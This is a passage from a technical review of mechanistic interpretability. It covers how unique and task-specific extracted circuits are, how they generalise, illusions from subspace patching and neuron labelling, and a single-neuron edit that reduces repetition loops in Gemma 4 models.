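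The guarantee covers changes to the prompts but not to the ablation, the metric or the search algorithm, all of which Mahale varied. It also doesn't show that the circuit is unique. If a search always selects the same one of two equally good routes, the method will certify that route and exclude the other. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a different guarantee for vision models. It proves that a given circuit agrees with the model throughout a continuous range of inputs, but two different circuits could both meet that standard.

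## Does the circuit belong to the task, and does it hold on other inputs?

A circuit for addition explains little about addition if the model needs the same parts for every other task, even if every search returns that same circuit. Li and Subramani therefore also measure whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across individual examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms the task more than removing another task's circuit does.

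They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard sections of the ARC science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the parts that made this selection in at least half of the examples. They then calculated

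reuse = average share of an example's selected parts that belong to the task's circuit

specificity gap = drop on the task from removing its own circuit − average drop on the task from removing another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points. The results depended heavily on the size of the parts:

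| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across inputs but hardly specific to the task, and neuron circuits have the opposite problem. Li and Subramani found that sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

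Removing any tenth of a model is likely to do harm. As a control, Li and Subramani removed random sets of parts from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. On most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the random set, so the circuit does contain important parts. The main exceptions were Boolean logic, where the difference was small, and the neuron circuit for IOI, whose removal left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

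Much of the lack of specificity comes from MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the parts in EAP-IG's circuits were MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with a tenth of the model's 234 parts has about 23 parts, so each task's circuit probably includes most of the blocks. Removing that many would ruin performance on almost any task, so a gap near zero is unsurprising. There would also be too few blocks outside the circuit for a properly matched control.

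Overlap between circuits can also obscure the parts that are specific to one task. When Li and Subramani removed only the parts that the addition circuit didn't share with another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. No other task had a comparable set of task-specific parts.

The circuits depended more on the extraction method than on the task. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a Jaccard overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. Someone who compared two published circuits without checking their extraction methods could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

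Evidence that neurons specialize by type of task is stronger in larger models. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning). They used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. Replacing those neurons' activations with ones from an altered prompt lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% on tasks in other domains. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else.

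These neurons seem to belong to a domain more than to a single task, since removing one task's neurons also hurts performance on related tasks. Han and colleagues ranked neurons for whole tasks, so their results don't show whether the same neurons matter on each example. Li and Subramani's low reuse figures could therefore hold in these models too.

### Other versions of the same task

Makou and colleagues' copying circuits worked almost as well on rare words as on common ones, but prompts can differ in more than vocabulary. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 32 variants of four tasks. The variants change the wording, complexity or subject matter but keep the rule that gives the answer. In the entity binding task, the prompt lists which item is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose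 in box C, and the model has to name the item in one of them. This task's variants ask about items in different positions in the list.

The researchers found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG and tested it on another variant of the same task. They counted a failure if it scored worse than that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. These are the results for 136 pairs of variants:

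| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Any shortfall larger than the noise counts as a failure, so some of the failures may be small, but others are large. In Qwen, the circuit for the first item in the list had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task, because when a pair fails in only one direction, the variant on which the circuit fails might just need a few extra parts.

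A good score on a mixed set of prompts doesn't rule out several mechanisms. The same researchers combined addition and entity binding prompts in equal numbers and looked for a single circuit in Llama:

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does both tasks well, and 98% of its edges also appear in at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher who assumed that all the prompts were one task would have no reason to doubt it. The paper proposes grouping prompts by which edges matter to them before searching for circuits. This separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions, but on the other pairs its groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

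The same heads may use different information on different prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt. For each head that attends strongly to a position, they look for a small set of contributions from earlier parts of the model without which the attention weight would fall below a threshold. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small's circuits grouped by the order of the names, and Pythia 160M's grouped by smaller changes in wording. When they translated the task into other languages, the components were largely the same, but the signals passing between them often differed, which a list of heads would not show.

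### A circuit that outperforms its model

The usual score can also give a false impression of how well a circuit generalises. Wang and colleagues had made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name more often by repeating "Mary" as well as "John". Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on prompts with one or two extra mentions of "Mary". By Wang and colleagues' account it should have struggled, but it did much better than the model (the figures are average logit differences):

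| Prompts | GPT-2 small | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The ablation itself led the circuit to the answer. The circuit keeps information about repetition only at the second "John", because no other positions were needed in the search that produced it. Mean ablation therefore removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated, so the S-inhibition heads can only steer the name movers away from "John". In the intact model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary", which helps explain why the model's prediction is less certain.

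When Nainani and colleagues searched for a circuit again on the new prompts, they found all the same heads, with extra edges from the additional names. The edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% for prompts with two Marys and 85% for those with three. So the heads carry over, but the original circuit's score on the new prompts comes from a procedure the model doesn't follow.

### Agreement on familiar data

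Two subnetworks can also agree with a model on the data used to find them but behave quite differently on other data. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) trained BERT on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Answering yes whenever the sentences share most of their words is a crude shortcut that works on many MNLI examples. Another dataset, HANS, contains pairs on which this shortcut fails, such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

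One study pruned half of BERT's heads and MLP blocks using a learned mask, with each of 12 random seeds. On MNLI, every subnetwork's accuracy was within about 3 points of the full model's. On HANS pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. The subnetwork that did best on these pairs got only 19.5% of the doctor-and-president pairs right, compared with 86.7% for the full model.

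When the masks removed 70% of the parts, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MNLI but got almost nothing right on HANS. A researcher who tested one of them only on MNLI might conclude that BERT mostly counts shared words. That would describe the subnetwork fairly well, but the full BERT model had learned to do better.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) produced an even sharper contrast in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* by choosing what their masks should do. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. Every training example fitted both the rule "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and the rule "move the main clause's auxiliary to the front". For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule produces a grammatical question.

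Partway through training, one model applied the grammatical rule to 30% of such sentences. Training a mask over its attention heads on 100 of these sentences produced a subnetwork that got 100% right. Another mask, trained to fail on these sentences while staying accurate on familiar ones, produced a subnetwork that got 0% of the new sentences and 100% of the familiar ones right. Pruning can create functions that a model doesn't use, but the same procedure failed on random networks. It also failed to find the simpler rule in a model whose training data included sentences that contradict that rule, even after Ahuja and colleagues tried 128 combinations of settings. The two subnetworks therefore reflect something the model had learned, and testing them only on familiar sentences would not have revealed the difference between them.

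### Simplifying the vectors

Researchers often simplify a head's keys and queries as well as the graph around it. They keep only the few directions along which the key and query vectors vary most, because these are easier to plot and interpret. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model with these simplified vectors still behaves like the original.

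One study trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. Keeping only four dimensions of the second layer's keys and queries preserved nearly all of the model's predictions on bracket arrangements seen in training. On new arrangements, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often made different predictions.

The strongest directions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. A head with only this information could not distinguish depth 3 from depth 5. That may not matter on easy sequences, but on harder ones the model needs the weaker directions that the simplification discards. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this in a small network that computes an easy and a hard feature. With two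 dimensions left, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance.

Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced each position to put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket, the simplified model slightly outperformed the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. Extracted circuits can have the same effect when they don't reproduce the model's mistakes on the original task.

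The researchers found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, left 75% of the model's correct predictions of repeated names unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in other programming languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, so unfamiliar inputs don't always expose a bad simplification.

### Repairing a model through its circuit

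An engineer who wants to correct one behaviour would like to change only the parts responsible for it. Bhaskar and colleagues' BERT seems to offer an easy case. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that failed on HANS, and four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences. Removing them might be expected to cure the model of its shortcut. It does the opposite:

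| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject and object swapped (HANS) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| 4.0 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 | 80.4% | 3.6% |

The heads that detect shared words also supply information that other heads use to detect when the shortcut is wrong. An engineer who checked only MNLI would see a 3-point loss and might accept the change.

Li and Subramani's results suggest a related problem, since editing a part that many tasks share could affect all of them. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a model on one kind of reasoning changes its performance on another kind more when their circuits are more similar, though similar kinds of reasoning might also affect each other for other reasons. Individual facts don't have separate circuits either. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), circuits for 200 questions in GPT-2 Large overlapped far more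 than random sets of the same size. According to the paper, this can save computation because a new edit can start from an old circuit. But the overlap also makes it harder to change one fact alone.

Limiting further training to the parts that a localisation method selects may not help. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that this restriction made a model's circuits shift more than unrestricted training did, and concluded that the methods had frozen parts the model needed in order to adapt.

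Targeted repair may still be possible, but these findings affect how to test it. *RESCUE* (2026) looks for circuits behind a model's errors. It removes a candidate circuit and measures accuracy both on problems the model had got wrong and on those it had got right. It then trains only that circuit's parameters and checks the result on eight other benchmarks. Bhaskar and colleagues' example shows why those benchmarks should include unfamiliar inputs.

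### Reusing and combining circuits

Sharing parts between tasks can also be useful, because what researchers learn from one task may apply to another. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives the best-known example, comparing the IOI task with questions about coloured objects in GPT-2 medium. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. The two circuits contained 32 different attention heads in total and shared 25 of them.

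GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always named one of the three colours. In the IOI task, inhibition heads steer attention away from the wrong name, but Merullo and colleagues noticed that these heads did not do the same for the wrong colours. When they made three of these heads and one negative name mover attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

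This intervention is useful as a test of the explanation but not as a repair, because the researchers had to know the wrong answers to direct the heads to them. The heads that copy colours paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the IOI account predicts, and changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. Li and Subramani object that shared parts don't prove a shared algorithm, since every task might need those parts. The predicted change in the copying heads is better evidence against that objection than the 78% overlap.

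Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried combining circuits directly. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings, then used learned masks to find a circuit of neuron-level activations for each operation. "Repeat" writes a string twice, "reverse" writes it backwards, and "echo" writes it once and then adds its last symbol again. These are the accuracies when they kept every part that was in either the repeat or the reverse circuit:

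| Circuit | Repeat | Reverse | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 86% | 12% | 6% |
| Reverse | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Both together | 69% | 10% | 78% |

The combined circuit can do a task that neither circuit could do alone. However, the full model already performs "echo" perfectly, and both circuits share many parts with its echo circuit, so combining them may have restored enough of that circuit to do the task. The combined circuit also lost almost all ability to reverse a string, which would be strange if the two circuits were independent modules.

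## Why single neurons and single directions mislead

Single neurons can mislead as units of explanation, even though Li and Subramani found circuits of neurons more specific to a task than circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks. Researchers usually label a neuron by running many texts through a model and looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) labelled neurons this way on several datasets and found that the labels changed with the dataset.

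### One neuron, three labels

They used about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT puts a special token at the start of each text, and they used the final vector at that token to represent the sentence. A "neuron" in their study is one of that vector's 768 coordinates, not a hidden unit of an MLP block.

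On the Quora data, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked what songs by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash mean. On the question-answering data, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each dataset on its own would have supported a clear label for the neuron, but the three labels would have been different.

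Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also both found a pattern in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction. A recognisable pattern in the top sentences for a neuron or direction is therefore no evidence that the model uses it to represent anything.

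Bolukbasi and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction will often be neighbours, so they have something in common. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 24 sets of sentences, and another reported 23 in 40.

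Some directions follow the same property across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within one dataset, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets, but most of the trends in any one dataset did not hold in all the others.

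So checking several datasets is an obvious precaution. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this for neurons that promote a particular next word, and the top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of a varied collection of texts. But even a label that holds across datasets describes only when a neuron is active. Huang and colleagues tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and found that neurons whose activity closely followed a concept could have little or no effect on predictions involving that concept.

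### More features than neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in 2022. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose later parts of the model measure each feature by taking the dot product with its direction and setting negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the model recovers the feature perfectly. If the second and third are both active, their vectors add up to (−1, 0) and the results are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so each active feature registers at half strength. This interference matters little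 if features are rarely active together.

The first coordinate responds to all three features, and the second is positive for one feature and negative for another, so neither represents a single feature. A researcher who labelled the coordinates separately would get two confusing labels, even though the three features are simple.

In the BERT result, random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, so it is not clean evidence of superposition. But superposition is still possible, which is a good reason to look for directions instead of neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats patching a neuron as a special case of patching a direction, where the direction is the neuron's axis.

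### Features that need two dimensions

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange both the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

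A circle suits arithmetic on days of the week because adding days becomes a rotation. With seven days evenly spaced, each step is 51.4 degrees, and Sunday is next to Monday. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62, so that coordinate alone cannot distinguish them. Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). Patching only the first coordinate from Thursday into Monday gives (−0.90, 0), which points halfway between Thursday and Friday.

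A point between two days on the circle may not represent anything in the model. Engels and colleagues thought that the circle might represent time continuously, since phrases like "early morning" shifted a day's vector towards the previous day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as much as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy". Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

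Moving around the circle at an early layer also changed the model's later activations in steps. They changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better described as seven separate states. The steps are weaker evidence for this than the train test, because nobody has established that low sensitivity reliably marks the activations a model normally produces. The seven states still need two dimensions, but whether models calculate with the circle is less settled. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute.

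### A patch that creates its own pathway

Researchers can also search for a direction by its effects. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the model's output in the desired way. If v is a direction of length 1, patching it from a source input into a base input gives

h_patched = h_base + [v · (h_source − h_base)] v

Patching along a direction v changes only the part of the activation along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can succeed even if v doesn't carry the information that differs between the two inputs.

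Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden state is h = (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first hidden unit has no effect on the output. The second would affect it but is always 0. The third carries the number. Now patch along (1, 1, 0), taking x = 1 as the base and x = −1 as the source:

1. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), so the difference between them is (−2, 0, −2).
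2. Scaled to length 1, the direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The part of the difference along it is (−1, −1, 0).
3. Adding this to the base state gives (0, −1, 1).
4. The output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, exactly what the network gives for the source input.

The direction therefore seems to carry x to the output, although it leaves out the only unit that does. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would change nothing, because the output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is 0 for both inputs. Patching along the combined direction takes the difference between the inputs from h₁ and writes part of it into h₂, where it affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant, and prove that an equal mixture of the two has the largest effect.

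In each MLP block of GPT-2 small, the matrix W_2 turns 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Activity along many of these dimensions will still differ between two prompts.

### The illusion in GPT-2

In the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that indicates which of the two names came first. The S-inhibition heads write this signal and the name movers use it. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the block's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both on new names and an unseen sentence template.

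They split each direction in two. For the MLP direction, the connected part is the part that can affect the block's output. For the residual stream, where no part is strictly disconnected, they used the part that the name movers' queries can pick up. The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed, where anything above 100% means that the wrong name overtook the right one on average:

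| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP block removes nearly half of the logit difference, though patching the entire block slightly increases it. Most of that direction's effect disappears when its disconnected part is removed, whereas the residual stream direction keeps its effect when the same is done to it. Among the attention heads, only the S-inhibition heads write different amounts to the residual stream direction depending on the order of the names.

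The same can happen with facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained directions that changed the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". Patching only the connected part of a direction no longer changed the completion, and patching the whole MLP block had a negligible effect.

Makelov and colleagues relate this to ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a simple matrix, abᵀ, to W_2. Hase and colleagues had found that ROME works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention almost completely fails without its disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a new pathway, so its success doesn't show where the fact was stored.

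### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, answer this criticism in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as reflecting how networks distribute information, and argue that the proposed test would also reject good explanations.

Wu and colleagues apply the test for illusory directions to h₃ in the copying network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They report that patching only the connected part keeps 20% of the effect, so even the unit that obviously carries x counts as illusory by this test.

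That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Scaling it back to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, restores the full effect. But the same is true of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), whose connected part lies on the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, because it has only one output number. The test is more informative for a block with 768 outputs.

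No input produces either (0, −1, 1) or (1, 0, −1), the result of patching h₃, so checking whether a state occurs normally doesn't distinguish the two patches either. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the axes would make the misleading direction look like the natural one. They argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the activations of an MLP block with the residual stream, which have different functions.

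Wu and colleagues next object that the IOI effect is too small. The MLP direction changed the prediction to the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a patch can remove half of a tiny logit difference without changing the model's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts usually share a signal, so one part can matter without reversing the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues' own results support this reply. A direction trained in any single head of layer 8 reversed the answer 0% of the time, even though two of those heads are S-inhibition heads.

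The objection to the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it might have learned only to produce one particular answer. This weakens the claim that such directions represent a fact in any general sense, but it matters less for the argument about ROME, which is designed to edit individual facts.

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Someone who wants to control the output can use a dormant pathway even if the model ordinarily doesn't, but the MLP direction is misleading for someone asking how GPT-2 small normally does the IOI task. The best evidence for this is a control in which Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP block random weights, trained a direction in its activations, and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This direction reduced the logit difference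 even more than the original one, although the random block had learned nothing, so such an effect isn't evidence of what the real block learned.

### When a part does more than the whole

The block could still contain two real signals that normally cancel. In the copying network, patching along (1, −1, 0) gives (0, 1, 1) and an output of 3, a change of +2, while patching along (1, 1, 0) changes the output by −2.

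Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a simpler account of this cancellation. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output. For fairly small changes,

effect of patching direction d ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

effect of patching the whole state ≈ w · Δ

If directions at right angles to one another cover the whole space, their effects add up to the effect of the whole state. In the copying network, the effects of (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are −2, +2 and −2, which add up to −2. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together move the output the opposite way. That opposing effect need not come from a second mechanism. Here, the patch along (1, 1, 0) lowers h₂ by 1 and the patch along (1, −1, 0) raises it by 1, although neither input changes h₂.

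A search that rewards larger effects favours such directions. By this formula, the strongest single direction in the copying network changes the output by −4.16, more than twice as much as replacing the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found similar excesses in real models. On film reviews, DAS learned a direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B that changed the answer three times as much as copying the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding it for larger effects.

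This also limits what the successful case in GPT-2 small shows. The residual direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. The direction passed the other checks, so it probably carries the position signal, but the extra 17 percentage points are not evidence that it isolates the signal especially well. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that share as little information as possible, without rewarding the effect. This should rule out the misleading split, because its two halves are closely related.

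### Groups of neurons

Groups of neurons can also mislead. Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Removing a particular group of 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba", while removing 18 random ones left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz asks how much such a result establishes. He tested groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, rather than Goodfire's neurons, and could try all 4,096 subsets of each group.

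In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons seem to help the model recall capitals.

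But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically differing by 0.12, compared with a usual size of about 2.5. Setting them to zero had removed a constant that the model relies on, and there was no sign that the neurons carried information about a particular country. Zeroing random neurons could not reveal this, because it shows only that the selected neurons matter more than most.

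The second experiment used riddles with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone, whose answer is "Simba". A riddle counted as flipped if the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the final one:

| | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
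|---|---|---|---|
| Riddles flipped by the 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Riddles flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped riddles with two separate subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

These neurons are more closely tied to the content. The same group had little effect on other riddles, even when given activations from those riddles' own first steps. But copying in activations from an unrelated riddle still lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba".

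In 17 of the 28 flipped riddles, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. That makes it hard to single out either subset as the one responsible, just as it is hard to single out one circuit when several pass the same tests. But the model doesn't necessarily have two mechanisms. The neurons' effects mostly add up, so separate subsets can arise just because the margin is small. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the 12 include two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap.

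The data fit this explanation. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped riddles with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, and he identified the separate subsets from the logits without checking the text the model would generate.

### Controls, and an edit that works

Comparing a chosen neuron with random ones is useful, but each kind of claim needs a further control:

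| Claim | Control | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| This neuron responds to a concept | Collect top examples from several datasets, and from random directions | The theme changes, or random directions look just as meaningful |
| This direction carries the information | Patch the whole state at the same place, and the connected part alone | The whole state does much less, or the connected part does little |
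| This block learned the direction | Repeat the search with random weights in the block | The search works just as well |
| These neurons hold the content of this question | Insert their values from other questions | The answer hardly changes |
| All of these neurons are needed | Test subsets, and report the original margin | A few of them are enough |

Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because every update to a position passes through it, and then checking which parts of the model write to the direction and which use it. Both directions and neuron groups need testing on examples that were not used to choose them.

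A single-neuron edit can still be useful. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which tend to repeat themselves when writing long lists, in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026). When asked to list the 88 constellations, the small E2B model got most of the first 47 entries right, then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. It looped in seven of eight attempts.

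The researchers ranked neurons by activation times gradient and tested edits on complete answers. Multiplying one layer-10 neuron's output weights by −0.8 stopped every loop on the prompts used to choose the edit. The neuron had been pushing the model towards repetition, and the negative factor reversed that effect. Strengthening a second neuron, in layer 12, reduced the harm that the first edit did to benchmark scores.

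They then tested their chosen edits, without further changes, on new prompts and random seeds in four Gemma 4 models. The edits ranged from two neurons in E2B to 1,062 in the largest model. Loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers, with no detectable loss on general benchmarks. Most of this improvement came from two models other than E2B. In E2B, the chosen edit clearly did better than random edits of the same size when the model answered directly, but not when it reasoned first.

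Lazaridis and colleagues don't claim to have found the circuit that causes loops. In the E2B model, the strongest signal for the repeated word was in layers 13 to 15, but the most effective edit was in layers 10 and 12. In two of the larger models, the ranking of neurons changed greatly from one looping answer to another, even for the same prompt. The edit also gives the model no new knowledge, so a list that no longer loops can still be incomplete or wrong.
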